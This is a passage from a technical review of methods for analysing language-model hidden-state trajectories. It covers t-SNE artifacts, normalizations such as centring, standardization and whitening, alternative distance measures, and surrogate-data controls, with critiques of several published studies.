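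A spike token can disappear in the same way. In the earlier example, one state of norm 1,000 is equally far from 200 ordinary states of norm 20. Its weights to all of them are the same, so t-SNE should place it among them or close by, while a PCA plot shows it far away. A t-SNE plot without visible outliers is therefore not evidence that the spike tokens are gone. In a plot of many texts, the first tokens should form a small island, because their states are nearly the same and they are each other's nearest neighbours.

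### When the clusters are real

t-SNE does find clusters that are well separated. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the groups in the data are compact and far enough apart, gradient descent produces a plot in which they are separate. These results do not conflict with the impostor theorem, because they start from the data and not from the plot. Strong clusters in the data lead to clusters in the plot, but weak ones can lead to the same plot.

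Real data may not satisfy the conditions of the proofs. Bergam and colleagues report that Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to separate even after reasonable tuning, and that these datasets did not meet the separation condition of Arora and colleagues.

False clusters can arise in t-SNE's first stage, called early exaggeration. For the first few hundred steps, the algorithm multiplies all the $P_{ij}$ by a constant, which pulls neighbours together. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) summarizes a result by Cai and Ma that this stage approximates spectral clustering, a method that groups points by their links in a network. If the data have only weak clusters, this stage must end early enough to keep false clusters from forming. If the points start at random positions, the relative positions of the clusters are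 meaningless.

Coda and colleagues illustrate this with ten groups in ten dimensions that are all equally far from each other. t-SNE placed some of the groups in a ring around the others, which readers could easily mistake for a real centre and periphery. A plane can hold at most three points at equal distances, so any two-dimensional plot of ten such groups shows an arrangement that is not in the data. Starting from a PCA layout helps somewhat, because the initial large-scale arrangement then reflects the data.

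### Running the algorithm many times

Running t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds can reveal some false clusters, but not all. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They aligned the plots by shifting, rotating and scaling them, then measured the remaining differences. The plots were nearly identical across runs for some datasets but varied greatly for others. For one dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

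More worryingly, they found that for points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, the median of 1,000 plots looked almost identical to a single plot, yet showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution does not have. A new seed changes the optimization but not the sample, so the sample's accidental gaps produce the same neighbour weights in every run.

Nylund and colleagues therefore also changed the data before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure with little effect on standard quality scores. More noise generally preserved the large-scale arrangement better but the local neighbourhoods worse.

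The researchers tried five ways of showing how the plot varies between runs. One draws each point at its median position, coloured by how much it moves. The others are a row of different plots, an ellipse around each point, lines that follow each point from run to run, and a density map of all runs together. The ellipses show which points and clusters are uncertain, and the row of plots shows whether the clusters change. The researchers have not yet tested which version helps readers most.

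### Each text can form its own island

For trajectories, false clusters can arise even when every text has the same distribution of states. Take 100 texts of 300 tokens each and let all the states come from the same stationary process, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring states and variance $V$. No text has its own topic or region. At a perplexity of 30, the t-SNE formula gives these weights:

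| Pair of states | Average squared distance | Weight compared with a state from another text |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | $0.20V$ | 59,000 times as large |
| 5 tokens apart | $0.82V$ | 1,300 times as large |
| 20 tokens apart | $1.76V$ | 4 times as large |
| Different texts | $2V$ | the same |

The two adjacent tokens get about 55% of a state's total weight, and all tokens within 30 steps get 86%. The rest is spread over nearly 30,000 other tokens. The plot should therefore consist of about 100 separate threads or islands, one for each text. Colouring the points by text would make each text appear to occupy its own region, even though the average squared distance between two states of the same text is only 6% smaller than between states of different texts. That difference comes entirely from tokens close together in time.

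The shape of a thread is also hard to interpret. Each state has its own scale $\sigma_i$, so a passage with steps ten times as long as elsewhere gets nearly the same weights between its own states. Bunched points are therefore not evidence that the steps got shorter. A large jump in the states usually breaks the thread, because the states after the jump are closer to each other than to those before it. But a thread can also break without a jump, because gradient descent can stop at an arrangement in which a thread that started out tangled remains cut into pieces. To tell the two apart, a researcher can compare the length of the step at the break in the full space with the lengths of the other steps.

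Many researchers reduce the states to about 50 principal components before they run t-SNE. The leading components follow the slowest changes in a trajectory, as with the random walks earlier, so this step can strengthen the links between states that are close in time. It can also remove much of the variation, as with the 40 components in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, so a state's nearest neighbours may change. PCA also does not stop t-SNE from exaggerating clusters. In a simulation by Bergam and colleagues, t-SNE was no longer exactly invariant to an added constant after PCA, but datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

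### A t-SNE plot of reasoning steps

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used t-SNE to plot hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as it solved the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They asked the model to begin each reasoning step with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and recorded the state of the token just before each marker. They coloured these states by step number. The colours are mixed in the early layers and form more distinct regions in the deeper layers.

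Using one state per step avoids much of the thread problem, because successive points are many tokens apart. The plot can show that states with the same step number are often neighbours, but not how far apart the regions are, whether their order is meaningful or what route the model takes between them. The description of the plot gives no perplexity, seed or starting layout, so a reader cannot judge how much the regions depend on them.

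The researchers also trained linear classifiers on all 4,096 coordinates to distinguish each step from the others. Accuracy for step 1 was above 0.99 in every layer. For step 5 it was between 0.58 and 0.77 in layer 0, depending on the version of the model, and rose above 0.90 only after layer 6. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59. The full space therefore contains information about the step number, which the plot alone could not have shown.

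Two details limit the conclusion. First, if the model begins its answer directly with "Step 1", the state before it belongs to the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every question. The classifier can then recognize step 1 from the token alone, and its near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that it does. Second, the instruction-tuned model used 4.5 steps on average, so at most 22% of its step states can belong to step 5. A classifier that always answers "not step 5" would be right at least 78% of the time, unless the accuracy figures weight the two classes equally.

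Sun, Dong and colleagues conclude that the regions reflect progress in reasoning and not formatting. Their best evidence is that the classifiers still reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 in the best layer on answers the model wrote without a prescribed format. But later steps also come later in the text, so the classifiers could do as well if the states encoded only the number of paragraphs so far. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out. Comparing the classifier with one given only the token's position would help to separate progress in reasoning from position in the text.

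### Measuring paths in the plane

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, also draw reasoning paths with t-SNE, but not from hidden states. After each sentence of reasoning on a multiple-choice question, they compute how improbable each answer option is under the model, scale these numbers to add up to 1, and use them as the state's coordinates. With five options, these coordinates have only four free dimensions, so the problem of nearly equal distances in thousands of dimensions does not arise.

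Plotting the states in two dimensions causes a different problem. StrategyQA, one of the datasets, consists of yes/no questions, so each state has two numbers that add up to 1 and all the states lie on a line. t-SNE spreads them over two dimensions, so any loops or side branches in the plot come from the algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues state that none of their main results depend on the geometry of the plane. But one supporting analysis uses the two-dimensional positions to compare the directness of paths, as defined earlier. Directness was 0.32 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which answered 84.4% of the questions correctly, and 0.20 for a tree-search method, which answered 75.8% correctly. Distances between islands in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and directness also falls as a path gets more steps. Computing directness from the original option scores, with a correction for length, would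 avoid both problems.

They also report that UMAP and a third method, PaCMAP, gave similar patterns. For UMAP at least, this is weaker support than it seems, because UMAP also weights states by their nearest neighbours and shares many of t-SNE's faults. Agreement with a measure computed from the original scores is better evidence, and they provide some, such as how often the option the model currently favours matches its final answer.

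### Checks that make a plot usable

- **Measure the separation in the full space.** The silhouette score of the original states shows how strong the groups are. A classifier tested on new texts shows whether the labels can be recovered, and its accuracy needs a comparison with always guessing the most common label.
- **Count neighbours in time.** For each state, a researcher can compute how many of its 30 nearest neighbours come from the same text and lie within 30 tokens. If most do, the islands may only reflect the order of the tokens. Using one state per text, at a comparable point in each, removes this effect.
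- **Vary the data as well as the seed.** Several runs with 1% to 5% noise, and several with some of the texts left out, show which clusters are stable. It is better to leave out whole texts than single tokens, because the remaining tokens of a text still form a thread.
- **Vary the perplexity or the number of neighbours.** A cluster that appears at only one setting should not support a claim. The published plot should state the setting, the seed, the starting layout and any reduction by PCA.
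- **Draw a PCA plot and list the norms.** Both reveal spike tokens that t-SNE and UMAP hide.
- **Run the same procedure on data without the claimed structure.** Surrogate trajectories with the same correlation between neighbouring states show how many islands the algorithm draws when there is nothing to find.

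## Which normalizations are defensible?

No single normalization suits every question about a trajectory. In a middle layer, dropping the spike tokens and centring on a corpus mean are usually safe. If a few coordinates still dominate after that, standardizing the coordinates or removing the strongest directions can help, but both have greater drawbacks. Whitening a short trajectory with its own covariance is never defensible, because it makes all the states equally far apart.

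A normalization consists of a formula and the data used to estimate its means, standard deviations or directions. The same formula can be harmless when fitted on a large corpus but destroy information when fitted on the trajectory itself.

### Dropping spike tokens

A simple rule drops every state whose norm is more than five times the median norm of its layer. The median is a better reference than the mean because a few spike tokens hardly affect it. The factor of five is arbitrary, and any similar value works where spikes are fifty times as long as ordinary states. Near the end of the network the gap narrows, and it is better to inspect the norms directly.

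Dropping spike tokens removes little information about the text, because a spike token's hidden state is almost the same in every text. But full stops and newlines can be spike tokens too, and dropping them also removes the boundaries between sentences or steps of reasoning.

Dropping a state in the middle of a trajectory also leaves a gap. In a stationary process where neighbouring states have correlation $a$, the squared distance across the gap is $1+a$ times that of an ordinary step. With $a=0.9$, the step across the gap is 38% longer than an ordinary one, so averages of step length should exclude it.

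The researcher has to remove spike tokens before estimating any means or variances. In the earlier example, a coordinate is 3,000 at the first of 128 tokens and near 0 at the rest, so its standard deviation is 264. Standardization divides the coordinate by 264 at every token, which shrinks differences of 1 between ordinary tokens to 0.004. The spike token still has a value of about 11.

### Centring on a corpus or on the trajectory

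Centring subtracts a mean vector from every state:

$$z_t = h_t-\mu$$

It removes the common offset, so it matters for norms, cosines between states and anything computed after a rescaling.

Subtracting a mean computed over many texts removes what those texts share. The mean should come from the same layer and the same kind of text as the trajectory. If the mean comes from encyclopedia articles and the trajectories from mathematics problems, all the mathematics states still share an offset equal to the difference between the two domains' means. Centring each domain on its own mean removes this offset. That is fine for comparing the shapes of paths, but it makes it impossible to tell whether the two domains occupy different regions.

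A trajectory's own mean also removes whatever is constant within that text, such as its topic. Two texts on unrelated subjects then both lie around the origin. Own-mean centring also fixes the average similarity in advance. The centred states of a trajectory with $n$ states add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_t z_t\Big\|^2=\sum_t\|z_t\|^2+\sum_{s\neq t}z_s\cdot z_t$$

and the average dot product of two different states is $-1/(n-1)$ times the average squared norm. If the norms are equal, the average cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.005 for 200 states and −0.25 for five. An average cosine near zero after this step is arithmetic and says nothing about the model.

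### Is centring enough?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue for centring hidden states in work on sparse autoencoders, which break the states into sums of a few learned directions. A common test of these autoencoders is whether two training runs learn similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. When the states share an offset, directions that stay near the data all lie in a narrow cone, so they look similar whatever they encode. Brzozowski and Chung grouped the states in layer 6 of Pythia-160m into clusters and found that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

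They reject the further step of standardization, which divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_{t,i}=\frac{h_{t,i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Their objection is that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If we rotate every hidden state by a matrix $Q$, and rotate all the weight matrices that read from or write to the residual stream to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions. RMSNorm does not prevent this, because it depends only on a vector's length, and we can move its learned gains into the next weight matrix.

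Euclidean distance and cosine do not depend on the choice of axes, since $(Qa)\cdot(Qb)=a\cdot b$ for any rotation $Q$, but the effect of standardization does. Suppose the states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 10,000 and 1. Standardization gives both a variance of 1, so neither direction dominates. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 5,000.5 and their correlation is 0.9998. Standardization then divides both by the same number, so the strongest direction still has 10,000 times the variance of the weakest.

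The argument for standardization is that centring still lets high-variance coordinates dominate comparisons between states. In the 768-coordinate example where one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the average cosine is already 0, yet that coordinate contributes 93% of the expected squared distance. Centring brings the average cosine close to zero almost automatically, whether or not a few coordinates determine which states look alike, so the fall from 0.362 to 0.002 cannot show that centring is enough.

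Extreme values also tend to occur in single stored coordinates, even if nothing about the model's function requires it. Training treats these coordinates differently from other directions because the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's update separately and the gains in RMSNorm act on one coordinate at a time. The concentration of extreme values in single coordinates is probably why Timkey and van Schijndel's standardization recovered so much agreement with human ratings in the late layers.

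*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* provides evidence on which problem matters more. It compares nineteen encoders, models that turn a text into one vector, and measures the share of each encoder's total variance that lies in its most variable coordinate. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance share of the top coordinate |
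|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |

Across the nineteen encoders, the variance share correlated at 0.95 with how much other similarity measures improved on the cosine, while the average cosine correlated at only 0.69. E5-large has a larger offset than Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, but no other measure beat the cosine by a useful margin for that model. An offset squeezes the cosines into a narrow range but mostly preserves the order of the pairs, whereas a dominant coordinate changes the order.

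Each side of the dispute is therefore right about a different distortion. To check which one is present, a researcher can drop spike tokens, centre the data, and compare the variance share of the largest coordinate with that of the first principal component. If both shares are small, centring is enough. If both are large and nearly equal, the dominant direction is a single coordinate and standardization will remove it. If only the component's share is large, the dominant direction is spread across many coordinates, as in the rotated example, and standardization will do little.

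Another drawback of standardization is that it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, whether or not the model uses it. The standard deviations should come from a corpus. If they come from the trajectory itself, the variances of the $d$ coordinates always add up to $d$, so every trajectory has the same total variance.

The normalization a paper reports may differ from what its code does. Brzozowski and Chung examined the method of an earlier paper in which Fel and colleagues reported standardizing the data. Neither the public notebook nor the accompanying software library standardized the data or even centred it.

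### Removing strong directions or changing the distance

The principal components do not depend on the choice of axes. Removing the $k$ strongest ones leaves

$$z'_t=z_t-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(z_t\cdot w_j)\,w_j$$

where the $w_j$ are the unit vectors of the components. This works against a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates, but it discards the directions entirely, including any information in them.

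The components need to be estimated from a corpus, not from the trajectory being analyzed. The first principal component of a random walk follows its slowest movement and accounts for $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the squared distance between the two ends of the walk. Removing it hardly changes the length of the steps but deletes most of the overall movement that directness is supposed to measure, so the directness of a 100-step walk falls from 0.10 to about 0.04.

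Another option is to keep the states and use a distance that is less sensitive to large differences. The sum of absolute differences, also called the L1 distance, does not square them:

$$d_1(x,y)=\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$$

A rank correlation uses only the order of the coordinates, so an extreme coordinate counts as the largest no matter how extreme it is. Canberra distance divides each absolute difference by $|x_i|+|y_i|$, so no coordinate contributes more than 1.

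The comparison of nineteen encoders tested these measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs, which people had labelled for how similar the sentences were or whether one followed from the other. An encoder counts as crowded if its top coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. The score is the rank correlation between the computed similarities and the labels. Plain cosine similarity scored 0.324 on average for the nine crowded encoders and 0.602 for the other ten. The table gives the change from these values.

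| Method | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Sum of absolute differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Cosine after removing the top ten directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

For the crowded encoders, removing the strongest directions helped more than changing the distance measure. It also cut the advantage of the best alternative measure by 87%, leaving little reason to switch. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%, so the effect does not come from having fewer dimensions. For the well-spread encoders, removing the strongest directions did some harm because those directions carry useful information.

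The nineteen measures did not include the cosine after centring on a corpus mean or after standardization. The study therefore shows that ranks beat the raw cosine on crowded encoders, but not whether they beat these simpler corrections. Most of the crowded encoders are plain language models, so their vectors resemble the states in a trajectory study. But the study compares whole sentences, and a better ordering of sentence pairs doesn't guarantee better distances between neighbouring tokens.

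Measures based on ranks or absolute differences depend on the choice of axes, as standardization does. For example, rotating the vector $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees changes its L1 length from 1 to 1.41. Ranking also requires centring the states first. If the coordinate means have a standard deviation of 3.6 and the states vary around them with a standard deviation of 1, the ranks mostly reflect the means, and two unrelated states have a rank correlation of about 0.9.

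Ranks suit questions about similarity better than questions about movement. A path computed from ranks shows how much the order of a state's coordinates changed, not how far the state moved.

### Whitening and the equal-distance trap

Whitening removes all correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance:

$$z_t=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_t-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and this version is called ZCA whitening. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) notes that any rotation of the result is also white. ZCA is the version that changes the original vectors least. Distances are the same in all versions and do not depend on the axes in which the states were recorded.

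The method fails if it fits $\Sigma$ on fewer states than there are coordinates and then applies it to the same states. Take $n$ states in $d$ coordinates with $n\le d$. Put the centred states into the rows of a matrix $Z$ and write its singular value decomposition as

$$Z=USV^\top$$

Centring makes the rows add up to zero, so $Z$ has rank at most $n-1$. Assume that it has exactly this rank, which holds unless some states are exact combinations of others. Then $U$ has $n$ rows and $n-1$ orthonormal columns. The covariance matrix is

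$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}VS^2V^\top$$

It has no inverse, because the states do not vary at all in the remaining directions. The usual remedy inverts it only in the directions where they do vary, which gives

$$Z\,\Sigma^{-1/2}=\sqrt{n-1}\;USV^\top\,VS^{-1}V^\top=\sqrt{n-1}\;UV^\top$$

The singular values $S$, which held the sizes of the path's movements in each direction, have cancelled. The dot products between the whitened states are the entries of

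$$(n-1)\,UU^\top$$

The matrix $UU^\top$ projects onto an $(n-1)$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional space. That subspace has only one direction at right angles to it. The columns of $Z$ add up to zero, so this direction is the vector of ones, $\mathbf 1$. There is only one such projection:

$$UU^\top=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

Every whitened state therefore has squared norm $(n-1)(1-1/n)$, and every pair has dot product $-(n-1)/n$. The squared distance between any two states is

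$$2(n-1)\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)+\frac{2(n-1)}{n}=2(n-1)$$

This number depends only on how many states there are. A trajectory of 200 states in 4,096 dimensions becomes 200 points that are all $\sqrt{398}$, or 19.9, apart. Its directness is $1/199$, every turning angle is exactly 120 degrees, and each of the 199 principal components explains the same share of the variance. A proof, a poem and a sequence of random vectors of the same length would all give these values. They are also the values expected from independent states, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's states are unrelated.

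Abramson and Goldstein prove in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* that $p+1$ points in $p$ dimensions are all equally far apart if and only if their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Whitening gives the points such a covariance, so it makes them equally far apart.

Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the eigenvalues before inverting them does not avoid this problem. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than all the non-zero eigenvalues, the distances remain almost equal. If it is much larger than all of them, whitening only divides the centred states by a constant. Intermediate values give results between these two, which depend on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

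Having slightly more states than coordinates isn't enough to make whitening safe either. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) counts the independent numbers needed to determine all the dot products in a dataset. For $n$ states in $d$ coordinates with $n>d$, the count is $nd-d(d-1)/2$ before whitening and at most $(n-d)d$ after it. With 5,000 states in 4,096 coordinates, it falls from 12.1 million to at most 3.7 million. With 100,000 states, about 98% can remain. These counts don't measure useful information, but they show that the fraction lost to whitening shrinks gradually as the sample grows.

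### What whitening costs with enough data

A whitening fitted on a large corpus and applied to new trajectories avoids this problem, but it still gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the states hardly vary. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) measured the effect in image encoders such as CLIP. The leading directions carried 66–69% of the squared norm before whitening and 9–27% afterwards, which is their share of the number of dimensions. After whitening, the rest of the squared norm came from weak directions that the encoder treats mostly as noise.

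Whitening can hide large separations, such as the one between the two groups in the t-SNE section. Their states have 4,096 coordinates with variance 1 and group means 30 units apart. The total variance along the line between the groups is $1+30^2/4=226$, so whitening shrinks the gap from 30 to 2. The average squared distance is then 8,190 within a group and 8,194 between groups. This difference is 0.02 standard deviations, compared with five before whitening. A linear classifier could still separate the groups perfectly, because whitening only stretches and compresses the space, but no distance-based measure would show them. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) describes the same effect, in which whitening amplifies the noise and shrinks the signal, making a randomly chosen projection less likely to show a separation.

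In-sample whitening can also hide relationships between norm and direction. Ahnouch and Elaachak embedded 5,000 pictures and their captions, then correlated each whitened vector's norm with its alignment with the strongest direction. The correlations were between 0.02 and 0.06 when they fitted the whitening on the same data, but −0.45 for pictures and −0.27 for captions when they fitted it on one half and measured the other. In-sample whitening forces the vectors' average squared component to be equal in every direction, so this relationship could not appear.

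They also found the whitened norm useful for measuring how unusual a vector is compared with the corpus. Its rank correlation with a density estimate that assumes no particular distribution was 0.80. A similar score could flag unusual states in a trajectory, but it should not be converted into a probability with normal-distribution formulas, which Ahnouch and Elaachak found to be wrong by orders of magnitude in the tails.

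### Two tests of whitening on language

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened the embeddings of GPT-2 and six other models. They estimated each covariance matrix from up to 100,000 Wikipedia samples and added 0.001 to the eigenvalues. The embeddings have at most 768 coordinates, so this was more than enough data. They compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) and sentence pairs (STS-B). The table gives the rank correlations before and after whitening for five of the models. SimCSE-BERT is a version of BERT trained to spread its sentence vectors apart.

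| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

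Whitening greatly improved GPT-2's cosines, which were almost useless before, but it made little difference or did some harm in models whose original space was already well spread. Ono and colleagues compared whitening only with the raw vectors, so the gains could come largely from the centring that whitening includes or from scaling down one or two coordinates. The average cosine fell to 0.04 or less in all seven models, but centring alone would probably do that.

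For GPT-2 and the BERT models, Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance from whole sentences, then applied it to word representations, each averaged over up to 20 sentences. The mean and covariance of these averages may differ from those of the data used for fitting. A trajectory study would have the same problem if it estimated the covariance from encyclopedia text and then measured reasoning.

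Ono and colleagues mainly study a test of social bias, which measures whether one group of words lies closer to pleasant words than another does. Across 70 combinations of model and test, whitening made 12 significant results insignificant and 10 insignificant results significant. In GPT-2, raw cosines associated weapons with pleasant words more strongly than they did musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was +1.05, and musical instruments had the stronger association, as they do for people. A normalization can therefore reverse a conclusion, and Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without it.

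The second test is closer to the study of hidden-state trajectories, although its paths come from people. In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) studied people who listed properties, such as the features of a tree, or words, such as as many swear words as they could. For each item, the researchers embedded everything the person had said up to that point, which gave one path per list. The paths of patients with Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia had longer steps and higher acceleration than those of healthy people.

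As a preliminary check, the researchers whitened OpenAI's embeddings and recomputed the measures. The values barely changed in the two datasets with about 20 items per list. In the Italian and German datasets, which had about five items per list, they fluctuated slightly in no consistent direction, which the researchers attribute to the short lists.

They do not report how many states they fitted the covariance on. They confirmed that its diagonal entries were close to 1 after whitening. This requires at least about as many states as coordinates, so they must have pooled many lists. If they had whitened each list separately, all steps within a list would have had the same length, and longer lists would have had longer steps.

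The check is weak evidence about hidden states, because OpenAI's embedding model is designed to compare texts. In the nineteen-encoder comparison, nine of the ten encoders trained for this purpose were well spread. Whitening may have changed little because there was little to correct, whereas the middle layers of a language model can have both a large offset and rogue dimensions.

### Unit length and the model's own normalization

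Dividing each state by its own norm leaves only its direction:

$$u_t=\frac{h_t}{\|h_t\|}$$

Scaling each hidden state to length 1 removes differences in length between tokens and layers. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that models use for long texts, does this before measuring curvature, so that a jump in norm does not count as a turn. The scaling also keeps a spike token from dominating the spectrum, because every vector has the same length, though the token's direction remains unusual.

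Scaling vectors to unit length does not remove an offset or a rogue dimension. In the comparison of nineteen encoders, the average advantage of the best alternative measure over the cosine was 0.026 both before and after scaling. Centring first removes the offset, but states very close to the mean then get the same length as all the others, and small random differences decide their direction.

If the only problem is that layers differ in scale, a gentler method is to divide all states of a layer by one number, such as their median norm. This leaves directness and turning angles unchanged and makes path lengths comparable between layers.

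Some researchers measure steps between states by the cosine distance, $1-\cos$, which is unsuitable for directness because it can give values above 1, the maximum directness should have. For three unit vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each step has a cosine distance of 0.29 and the first and last vectors have a cosine distance of 1, so the directness is $1/0.59=1.7$. The Euclidean distance between unit vectors, $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, gives a directness of 0.92.

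RMSNorm, the model's own normalization, scales each state to a fixed length and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The next part of the model receives the result, so states normalized this way suit questions about what a layer can read. Attention and the feed-forward network have separate gains, and the feed-forward network reads the residual stream after attention has added its update, so the two receive different normalized vectors for the same token. The gains can also enlarge rogue dimensions, as in the final norm of several models studied by Macocco and colleagues.

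Distances between hidden states after RMSNorm depend on the gains, but the model's output depends only on the product of the gains and the weights that follow. Sun and colleagues leave the gains out of their formula because a weight matrix always follows and can absorb them. For example, a gain of 2 on one coordinate followed by a weight of 1 gives the same output as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 2, but the distances between the normalized states differ.

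### Comparing predictions instead of states

At the last layer, a researcher can avoid the choice of axes and scale altogether by comparing the model's next-token probabilities. The Hellinger distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$, which give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, is

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance between two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no token has nonzero probability under both. Up to a constant factor, it is the Euclidean distance between the vectors of square-root probabilities, so it satisfies the triangle inequality and the usual path measures apply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and it changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

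The distance ignores any change that does not affect the next-token prediction, such as adding the same amount to every score. It also ignores information that the model stores for later, such as an intermediate result it will use ten tokens from now. Successive predictions in a text often favour completely different words, so many distances along the path are close to 1. If all of them were 1, the directness over $N$ steps would be $1/N$, and the path would again look like a sequence of unrelated states.

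The measure works better for comparing two versions of the same position, such as before and after an intervention on the hidden state. It should be computed from the model's actual predictions. The nineteen-encoder comparison also tested distances that convert an embedding's coordinates directly into probabilities, and on crowded encoders these scored about 0.14 below the cosine.

### Matching the normalization to the question

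Unless noted otherwise, the table applies when the researcher has dropped spike tokens from any layer that contains them and has fitted all means, variances and directions on a separate corpus. Comparing directness between texts also requires correcting for length.

| Question | Normalization | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How long or direct is the path in one layer? | None, or standardization if one coordinate dominates the steps | A few coordinates may decide the result |
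| Do two states from different texts resemble each other? | Centring on a corpus mean, then standardization or removal of the top directions if they dominate | The removed directions may contain information about the text |
| Do two kinds of text occupy different regions? | Centring both on one shared mean | Separate means erase the difference |
| How does a text depart from its own average? | Centring on the trajectory's own mean | The average cosine is fixed in advance |
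| Do paths in different layers have similar lengths? | Division by each layer's median norm | Rogue dimensions remain |
| Does the path change direction, whatever the norms? | Unit length, with Euclidean distances | Straight paths can bend |
| What can the next layer read? | The model's RMSNorm with its gains | The following weights change the distances again |
| Did an intervention change the next prediction? | Hellinger distance between next-token probabilities | Effects on later tokens are invisible |
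| Is a state unusual for this model? | Norm after whitening on far more states than coordinates | Weak directions dominate the score |

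## Which findings about trajectories have survived controls?

Only modest findings have survived controls. Successive layers do not add unrelated random vectors to the residual stream, and a tiny change to a prompt can lead a model to write a different text. The shape of a trajectory also slightly improves predictions of how long people take to read a word. Larger claims, such as that states move through a curved space or follow chaotic dynamics, still have simpler explanations that nobody has ruled out. Ruling them out usually requires surrogate trajectories, which match a real trajectory in chosen statistics and are otherwise random.

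### Surrogates made from the recorded states

The simplest surrogate is the same trajectory in random order. *Priors in Time*, a 2025 study of language-model states, builds it by applying a random permutation $\pi$ to the positions of each text, as *Priors in Time* (2025) sets out in its appendix:

$$\tilde x_t = x_{\pi(t)}$$

Shuffling the order of the states does not change their norms, average cosine or explained variances. It can change only measures that depend on order, such as path length and turning angle. A trajectory passes this test easily, because similarity between neighbouring states lowers the average turning angle below the 120 degrees expected after shuffling. In a long text, that difference is statistically significant even if nothing directs the path.

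Gaussian noise with matched covariance also removes clusters and extreme tokens. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the centred states, $\mu$ is their mean and the $g_{ti}$ are independent standard normal numbers, then

$$\tilde x_t=\mu+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ti}\,z_i$$

has the covariance of the real states. Spike tokens have to go first, because the surrogate would spread the variance of one extreme token over all the others. The covariance should also come from many texts. Suppose that a trajectory has 200 states at right angles to each other, which need 190 principal components for 95% of the variance. Surrogates drawn from that trajectory's own covariance need only about 120, because random draws cover the 199 available directions unevenly. The real trajectory would then look unusually high-dimensional for no good reason.

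Noise with matched correlation over time adds a memory:

$$\tilde x_t=\mu+a\,(\tilde x_{t-1}-\mu)+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with the matched covariance and $a$ is the correlation between neighbouring states. A trajectory usually has both slow and fast coordinates, so it is better to fit a separate $a$ for each principal component.

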